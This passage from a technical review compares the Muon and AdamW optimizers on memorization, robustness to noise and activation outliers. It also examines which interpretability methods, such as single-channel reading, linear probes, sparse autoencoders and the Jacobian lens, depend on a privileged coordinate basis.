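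Their own explanation is that Muon memorizes too readily. They trained models on text in which they had randomly reordered the tokens in half of the passages, so that a model could learn those passages only by rote. They then gave each model 128 tokens from its training data and asked for the next one:

| Optimizer | Correct, normal passages | Correct, shuffled passages |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9% | 65.0% |
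| AdamW | 90.1% | 55.8% |
| SGD | 93.4% | 32.9% |

Muon was best on the shuffled passages and worst on the normal ones. This resembles Dragutinović and colleagues' finding that Muon learns weak patterns alongside strong ones. But the test used passages from the training data, so even the scores on normal text partly measure memorization. The experiment also doesn't explain why the amount of pretraining data should matter.

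### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how well a model's predictions withstand disturbance. A language model's scores for the possible next tokens are called logits. If $h$ is the difference between the correct logit and the average wrong one, and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the wrong logits, the margin-to-spread ratio is

$$\rho=\frac h\kappa.$$

Suppose the correct logit is 10, and the wrong logits average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Then $\rho=4$. If fine-tuning acted like independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every logit, the expected share of wrong answers that stay below the correct one would be at least

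$$\frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2+1+2\sigma^2/\kappa^2}.$$

With $\sigma=2$, the example gives $16/19$, or 84%. A higher ratio improves this guarantee, but it is weak for a whole prediction because a single wrong token overtaking the correct one changes the answer.

Li and colleagues analyse a linear associative memory, similar to the one Wang and colleagues used, to see how optimizers affect the ratio. It stores $N$ facts in a $d\times d$ matrix $W$. Each fact has a random Gaussian key $u_i$ and value $v_i$, and $v_j^\top Wu_i$ is the logit of answer $j$ to question $i$. The number of facts per dimension, $\gamma=N/d$, stands in for the amount of pretraining data.

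After one step from zero, the weights are proportional to

$$G=\sum_k(v_k-\bar v)\,u_k^\top$$

under gradient descent, where $\bar v$ is the average value vector, and to the same matrix with all singular values set to one under Muon. The average margin over all facts is $\bar h=\langle W,G\rangle/(N-1)$, so

$$\bar h_{\text{GD}}=\frac{\lVert G\rVert_F^2}{N-1},\qquad \bar h_{\text{Muon}}=\frac{\lVert G\rVert_*}{N-1},$$

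where $\lVert G\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. With many facts per dimension, $G$ resembles a random Gaussian matrix, for which $\lVert G\rVert_F^2\approx\gamma d^3$ and $\lVert G\rVert_*\approx\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt\gamma\,d^2$. The spreads of the wrong logits are about $\sqrt{d^3(\gamma+2)}$ for gradient descent and $\sqrt d$ for Muon. Dividing each margin by its spread gives

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{GD}}}{\rho_{\text{Muon}}}\approx\frac{3\pi}{8}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+2}}.$$

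This ratio rises with $\gamma$, passes 1 near $\gamma=5$, and approaches $3\pi/8\approx1.18$. The full theorem gives the same limit and shows that the ratio increases with $\gamma$ once $\gamma$ is large enough.

Among all weight matrices of a given Frobenius norm, the one parallel to $G$ has the largest average margin, so gradient descent always has a larger average margin than Muon at equal norm. With few facts, gradient descent's wrong logits vary more than Muon's, which outweighs its larger margin. As facts accumulate, the spreads of the wrong logits become equal relative to the size of the weights, while gradient descent keeps its larger margin.

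The theorem is meant to explain experiments that compare Muon with AdamW, but it concerns gradient descent. When Li and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a sign step, which is AdamW's first step, the ratio reached only 0.93 at the largest value they tried, $\gamma=64$, so the one-step reversal didn't appear.

The model also predicts the wrong effect of size. In longer simulations with gradient descent, the crossover moved from $\gamma\approx4$ at 64 dimensions to about 10 at 512, whereas in language models it occurs at fewer tokens per parameter as size increases.

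Measurements on the language models themselves are more encouraging. The margin-to-spread ratio was higher in Muon-pretrained models with little data and in AdamW-pretrained models with a lot of data. Across 72 models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how much random weight noise a model could tolerate.

But the ratio doesn't fully explain the difference between the optimizers. In all 36 combinations of size and data, the AdamW-pretrained model tolerated more noise than the Muon-pretrained one, even with little data, where Muon had the higher ratio. In those low-data cases, the Muon model had the lower loss under noise only because its loss was lower before noise was added.

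### Muon-pretrained models and the fine-tuning optimizer

Qu et al. and Liu et al. found that Muon-pretrained models fine-tune better with Muon. Li et al. compared Muon and AdamW on GSM8K, using models with 60 million parameters, and found that neither was consistently better. AdamW had the better frontier at every amount of data when the models were pretrained with AdamW, but the two optimizers' frontiers were close when the models were pretrained with Muon.

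The small size of the effect does not seem to explain why the two papers' results differ. Qu and colleagues' gap of 0.03 nats would be hard to see on a frontier along which forgetting varies by more than a nat. But their gap for the Adam-pretrained model was even smaller, and Li and colleagues still found a clear winner when the model was pretrained with Adam.

The task doesn't obviously explain the disagreement either, since Liu and colleagues also used a mathematics task and found the mismatch in both directions. The amount of pretraining data is an unlikely cause, because Li and colleagues varied it widely. The groups set up Muon differently, including the learning rates for the weights it leaves to Adam, but nobody has tested whether this matters.

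The disagreement between the studies has limited practical effect. In all three controlled studies, Adam was better for fine-tuning Adam-pretrained models. For Muon-pretrained models, Muon was either better or about equal, so matching the pretraining optimizer is the safer default. However, Li and colleagues found that at large amounts of data, the AdamW-pretrained model had a better frontier than the Muon-pretrained one with either fine-tuning optimizer, so matching doesn't remove the disadvantage of Muon pretraining there.

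### Do outliers explain any of this?

Qu and colleagues compare the singular values of weights, and Li and colleagues use losses, logits and noise. Neither group reports a measure of activation outliers.

The sparsity score of Liu and colleagues comes closest. For an activation vector with $d$ coordinates, it is

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert_1}{\sqrt d\,\lVert x\rVert_2},$$

and lower values mean sparser activations. A Gaussian vector scores about 0.80. Replacing one of 1,000 Gaussian coordinates with the value 20 lowers the score to 0.69 and raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 83. Setting half of the coordinates to zero lowers the score further, to 0.56, but raises the kurtosis only to 6. AdamW's lower scores could therefore come from outliers, from many small coordinates, or from both.

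Outliers could still contribute to the mismatch. When one channel dominates a vector $x$, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is small relative to the vector's length, which by Liu and colleagues' argument limits the damage from Adam's updates. Rotating an Adam-pretrained model before fine-tuning would test this, because it spreads out the outlier channels without changing the predictions. The rotation should have little effect on how well Muon fine-tunes the model, except through the weights that Muon leaves to Adam. If the rotation removed Adam's advantage over Muon, that advantage would depend on the coordinate axes, though not necessarily on outliers alone.

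Axis-aligned outliers are a less likely explanation for the reversal with more pretraining data. Rotating the residual stream leaves every logit unchanged, so a model with large outlier channels and a rotated copy without them have the same margin-to-spread ratio. Gaussian noise in the weight matrices has no preferred axes, so both models should tolerate the same amount of it. The differences Li and colleagues measured between AdamW and Muon must therefore come from something rotation preserves, such as the singular values of the weights or directions in the residual stream with unusually large activations.

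## Interpretability methods and the choice of basis

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Some methods read single coordinates of the residual stream, which makes sense only if training has given those coordinates a role. Other methods look for directions and work the same way in any basis. A change of optimizer therefore affects coordinate-based methods much more than direction-based ones.

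### Which methods need a privileged basis

We can sort the methods by applying each one to a trained model and to a rotated copy in which $Qx$ replaces $x$. Both models compute the same function, so any difference in a method's findings comes from the coordinates.

Reading a single residual channel fails this test. In the copy, channel 275 is a mixture of all the old channels, so findings about the old channel 275 don't apply to the new one. Ranking channels by size and ablating a channel (setting it to zero to see the effect) fail for the same reason.

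A linear probe predicts some property of the text, such as its language, from a weighted sum $w\cdot x+b$ of the activations $x$. In a copy of the model whose activations are $Qx$, for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, the probe $Qw$ gives the same predictions, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qx)=w\cdot x$. Linear probing therefore doesn't depend on the choice of orthonormal basis. This remains true with a penalty on the squared length of $w$, but not with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which favours probes that use few coordinates.

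A sparse autoencoder (SAE) expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

$$x\approx b+\sum_k z_k\,d_k.$$

The directions $d_k$ usually outnumber the coordinates, but only a few of the coefficients $z_k$ are nonzero for any one token. Rotating all the directions, and the encoder that computes the coefficients, gives an equally good SAE for the rotated copy of the model. Training may not find this SAE, however, because the result also depends on the SAE's optimizer. For example, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained the SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* with Adam, which could find different features in a model and in its rotated copy, even though the best possible features are the same apart from the rotation.

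Hidden units in a feed-forward block are a separate case, because rotating the residual stream leaves their values exactly as they were.

| Method | Needs special residual coordinates? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ranking or ablating single channels | Yes | A rotation changes what every channel holds |
| Dividing each channel by its standard deviation | Yes | Each divisor belongs to one channel |
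| Cosine similarity, principal components | No | They depend only on lengths and angles |
| Linear probes | No | The probe can rotate with the activations |
| Sparse autoencoders | No, in principle | The learned directions can rotate too |
| Reading single hidden units | No | The nonlinearity fixes their axes |

The last row shows that the architecture gives a reason to examine individual hidden units, though a unit may not have one clear meaning. Adam's entrywise steps may add a second reason, because they also distinguish the hidden axes from other directions. If so, units in a Muon-trained model could be somewhat harder to interpret.

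### Is an outlier coordinate a by-product?

Outlier coordinates can arguably be ignored because transformers don't need them. Transformers train equally well when their layers work in unrelated bases, so Elhage and colleagues regard the alignment with the axes as a side effect of training. Which channels become largest also varies with the random seed. On this view, a huge value in channel 1415 is mostly a result of using Adam and reveals little about language.

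This argument applies only to the signal's position. The models that Dettmers and colleagues tested predicted text much worse without their outlier dimensions, so a signal can be necessary even if its alignment with an axis is accidental.

The size of a dimension's activations is still a poor guide to its importance. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) ablated single dimensions in the last four layers of four older language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet) and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The dimensions that dominated the similarity between tokens differed from those that most affected the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. The dimensions that dominated similarity correlated strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text.

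Dimension 275 in a GPT-2-scale model is a clearer case of an outlier coordinate with a function. The model has 768 channels and no bias in its output head. After 600 training steps, an activation entirely in dimension 275 would make the model predict tokens at roughly their overall frequencies, the sensible guess when nothing else is known. Feed-forward neurons signal confidence through this dimension by pushing it further negative in ambiguous contexts and back towards zero when they detect a specific fact.

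The function seems to have grown from an accident of initialization. The token for "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, and the most extreme coordinate of its random starting embedding was −3.72, in dimension 275. The growth then went as follows:

1. In the first step, tokens that often follow "the" moved their output weights for dimension 275 down, and other tokens moved theirs up. The tokens that moved down were mostly common ones.
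2. In the second step, feed-forward neurons learned to push activations towards common tokens, which meant pushing dimension 275 down. This made it more negative for 98% of inputs.
3. With nearly every input now negative in this dimension, the next update to the output weights strengthened the same pattern.

This account explains why the model needed a direction for token frequencies, but not why that direction lies so close to an axis. If the embedding entries started with a variance of about 1, dimension 275 held less than 2% of the squared length of the vector for "the". Nothing about a rotation-equivariant optimizer would make it amplify that 2% and not the rest. Something specific to the coordinates must have concentrated the growth. The obvious candidate is Adam's per-weight steps, which practical Muon setups also use for embeddings and output heads.

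A two-dimensional toy model trained with SGD is consistent with this interpretation. It spread what it learned over both dimensions when their starting values were random. The pattern common to all inputs ended up in the first dimension only when every input started with the value 10 there, an initialization that is not rotation-invariant.

Even in the larger model, the function is spread across several coordinates. The vector that best reproduces the token frequencies has about half of its magnitude in dimension 275 and a quarter each in dimensions 360 and 573. Dimension 360 favours tokens that begin a document, and dimension 573 favours those that continue a word. Someone who read only dimension 275 would find a real function but miss part of it. The evidence is informal and comes from observing the training of one small model.

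Massive activations may also have a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected pathway for decoding their answers. The usual outlier reappeared there, in a fixed dimension at the first token, and pressure to keep the pathway sparse made the outlier stronger. The paper takes this as evidence that the outlier serves a purpose, but the result also fits the explanation that the optimizer produces the outliers, since the same optimizer should produce them in a new pathway too. Repeating the experiment with an equivariant optimizer would help to separate the two explanations.

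### How a large coordinate distorts measurements

An outlier can dominate researchers' measurements, whatever it does for the model. For example, three tokens might have the activations $A=(20,1,1)$, $B=(20,-1,-1)$ and $C=(10,1,1)$, where the first coordinate is the outlier and the other two hold the content. $A$ has the same content as $C$ and the opposite content to $B$.

| Comparison | All coordinates | Without the first |
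|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0.990 | −1 |
| Cosine similarity of A and C | 0.998 | 1 |
| Distance between A and B | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Distance between A and C | 10 | 0 |

When all coordinates are included, the cosine similarity is almost the same for opposite content as for identical content, and the distance is smaller for the pair with opposite content. The lengths are also misleading, since $A$ is about twice as long as $C$ although their content is equally strong.

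Reconstruction error has the same problem. Suppose an autoencoder copies the first coordinate exactly and replaces the other two with their averages over the three tokens. It explains 93% of the variance but loses every difference in content among the tokens.

Rotating the three vectors together does not change these numbers, because they depend only on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. An optimizer that only rotates a large direction away from the axes therefore leaves the distortion unchanged, and reducing it requires shrinking that direction relative to the rest.

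Timkey and van Schijndel measured this effect by splitting the cosine similarity of two vectors into one contribution per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

They averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. In the model's final layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

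A coordinate that is large but constant would raise all similarities without changing their order, so Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether outliers affect the differences between pairs. They removed the top coordinate and recomputed the similarities. In XLNet's final layer, the new values explained 3% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's final layer they explained 82%, but removing three coordinates cut this to 23%. Removing coordinates hardly affected the similarities in early layers.

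The proposed remedy is standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. After this step, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. Subtracting the mean works in any basis, but dividing by the standard deviation works as intended only if the large directions lie along the axes. If a large direction is spread evenly over all the coordinates, they all have similar standard deviations, so the division barely changes the cosine similarities.

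Linear probes are less vulnerable to outliers, since a probe can give an outlier coordinate zero weight. But a penalty on the probe's weights favors directions with large activations. To change its output by 1, a probe needs a weight of only 0.05 on a coordinate that holds 20, but a weight of 1 on a coordinate that holds 1. The squared penalty is 400 times smaller for the larger coordinate. Delisle and Tan cite related evidence from Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who gave all principal directions equal variance before training SAEs. This improved probes that use a few SAE features, even though the SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

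### Sparse autoencoders and the dominant direction

The most detailed evidence concerns SAEs, which Delisle and Tan trained on the middle layers of ten models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, allowing 64 active features per token. Massive activations concentrated 70 to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component.

If $w_1$ is this direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share of the total variance, $U$, splits into

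$$U=w_1\,U_1+(1-w_1)\,U_{\text{content}},$$

where $U_1$ is the unexplained share along the dominant direction and $U_{\text{content}}$ the unexplained share of everything else. The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_1$ was negligible and $U_{\text{content}}\approx U/(1-w_1)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the content variance unexplained. The usual score understated the error by a factor of about 890.

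The dominant direction also distorted the ranking of features by importance. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by how much the model's loss rose when they removed it. They counted a feature as shared if an SAE trained with a different random seed had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features were not shared, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

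Unstable features are a general problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features of a large SAE on Llama 3 8B recurred when the SAE was retrained with a different seed. Delisle and Tan's results are surprising because the features that seem to matter most are the least stable.

They attribute this to the many ways of building one direction from several. Suppose the signal is 10 units along a direction $v$, and let $e$ be any direction perpendicular to $v$. An SAE can represent the signal with one feature along $v$ with a coefficient of 10, or with the two features $(v+e)/\sqrt2$ and $(v-e)/\sqrt2$, each with a coefficient of 7.07, because their parts along $e$ cancel. Both options reconstruct the signal exactly and stay within the limit of 64 features. Since $e$ is arbitrary, SAEs trained from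 different seeds can learn different pairs.

Removing one feature of the pair leaves $5v$ and an uncancelled $\pm5e$. In four models, removing only the parts outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage. These features therefore appear important mainly because of this cancellation, so their apparent importance is little evidence about any concept the model uses.

A penalty on the sum of the coefficients favours the single feature, because 10 is less than 14.1. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised recurrence among the top 50 features from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan prefer to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. Across all features, the proportion was still between 44 and 68%, so most of the ordinary instability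 has other causes.

Some common practices reduce the problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) rescales every input vector to the same length before training, so a token with a massive activation can't dominate the error through its length alone. Leaving out the first token also helps in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

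All of this applies whether or not the dominant direction lies along an axis, so Muon would help only if it shrank that direction. The GPT-2 measurements by Ruan and colleagues suggest that Muon shrinks it only slightly.

### Directions privileged by function

Some researchers use "privileged" for directions that matter to what a model does, whether or not they align with the coordinate axes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made the most extensive proposal of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text.

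Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, is a direction for one vocabulary item. The paper uses the term J-space for the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions with positive coefficients.

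The J-space doesn't need a privileged basis. In a rotated copy of the model, $J_\ell$ becomes $QJ_\ell Q^\top$ and $W_U$ becomes $W_UQ^\top$, so the product becomes $W_UJ_\ell Q^\top$. Each direction rotates with the activations, and its effect on the output is unchanged.

To test whether these directions are special, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the item's internal representation into a J-space part, with only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Before the model answered, they swapped one of these parts for the corresponding part of another item's representation. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size.

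This is partly true by construction, since the method selects directions for their effect on words. A broader test removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step reasoning problems fell almost to zero, but performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. The J-space seems to matter for more than naming words, though not for everything the model does.

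The next feed-forward block also amplified these directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, but it amplified the directions written by single hidden units no more than random ones. The amplification may also be partly due to the selection, because directions that later layers amplify tend to have larger effects on the output.

These results complement those of Delisle and Tan. Neither the size of a channel nor the variance along a direction reliably measures importance, since a direction with 99% of the variance can carry little information about content and a component with 6% can determine the model's output.

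In a forum post based on the preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda instead proposes starting from the unembedding direction of the token the model is about to predict. After removing this direction, Guda sorts the remaining variation between prompts from largest to smallest and divides it into successive groups. The measurements cover 18 models from six families.

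To test what the groups do, Guda scrambled the directions within one group at every generated token, at about 70% of the network's depth, in ten of the models. Scrambling the group with the most variance changed the first token of the answer in 64% of prompts and often changed the kind of answer. Scrambling the next group left the answer unchanged for about five tokens on average, and scrambling 12 random directions left it unchanged for about 22 tokens.

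The evidence that the prediction direction organizes all this is weak. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are usually within 2 degrees of perpendicular, so near-perpendicularity needs no explanation. Guda nevertheless finds it striking that the prediction direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. Removing a direction nearly perpendicular to the main axes hardly changes them, so the first group is close to the ordinary leading principal components. Scrambling that group disturbs the activations most simply because they vary most along those components.

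One comparison favours the proposal. Guda measured how tightly activations cluster locally in each group and found larger differences between groups than with ordinary principal components, especially for very varied prompts. But Guda also lists repeating the analysis with another token's direction as the decisive missing control, and acknowledges that the random directions are not a clean baseline. The work is a forum post and preprint by a single author, so it is best treated as a hypothesis for others to test.

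Showing that a direction is privileged by function requires comparing it with other directions under disturbances of equal size. Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison in their swap experiment. Guda's scrambling did not, because it preserves each group's size and therefore disturbs the groups by different amounts.

### Interpreting a Muon-trained model

In a model trained by a fully equivariant recipe, there is no more reason to rank residual channels by size or ablate the largest ones than to do the same along random axes. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation also no longer reliably corrects for dominant directions. Removing the leading principal components still works, and so do probes, SAEs and the Jacobian lens. The architecture still justifies reading hidden units.

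A model's label doesn't show which case applies, because typical Muon models still have per-channel gains and embeddings trained with Adam. A check needs only stored activations:

1. Collect residual vectors from every layer, before normalization, and keep the first token separate from the rest.
2. Compute the mean per-token kurtosis and the channel kurtosis.
3. Multiply all the vectors by one random orthogonal matrix and compute both again. Repeat this with a few other matrices to see how much the rotated values vary.
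4. Compute the share of variance along the first principal component, which the rotation leaves unchanged.

If the per-token kurtosis is far higher before the rotation than after, the axes are special, and single channels are at least worth examining. If it is about 3 both before and after, there is no sign of special axes. In either case, if the first principal component holds most of the variance, cosine similarity and the usual SAE scores need correcting.

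The rotation can also test an interpretability method directly. A researcher who finds meaningful channels should apply the same criteria to the rotated activations. If random axes look equally meaningful, the original axes are not special. For SAEs, one can train on both the original and the rotated activations, rotate the second set of features back, and compare the two sets. SAEs trained with different seeds already differ a lot, so only a larger difference counts as an effect of the coordinates.

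No published study seems to compare SAEs on otherwise similar language models trained with Adam and Muon. The nearest evidence comes from linear classifiers that Ruan et al. and Dragutinović et al. trained on the representations of image networks. These classifiers measure how much information is linearly accessible, but not whether the networks represent it along similar directions.

A direct comparison would need two language models with the same loss, several SAE seeds for each, and the dominant direction removed from both. Comparing feature directions would be meaningless because the two models have unrelated coordinates, so researchers would have to match features by when they are active on the same text.
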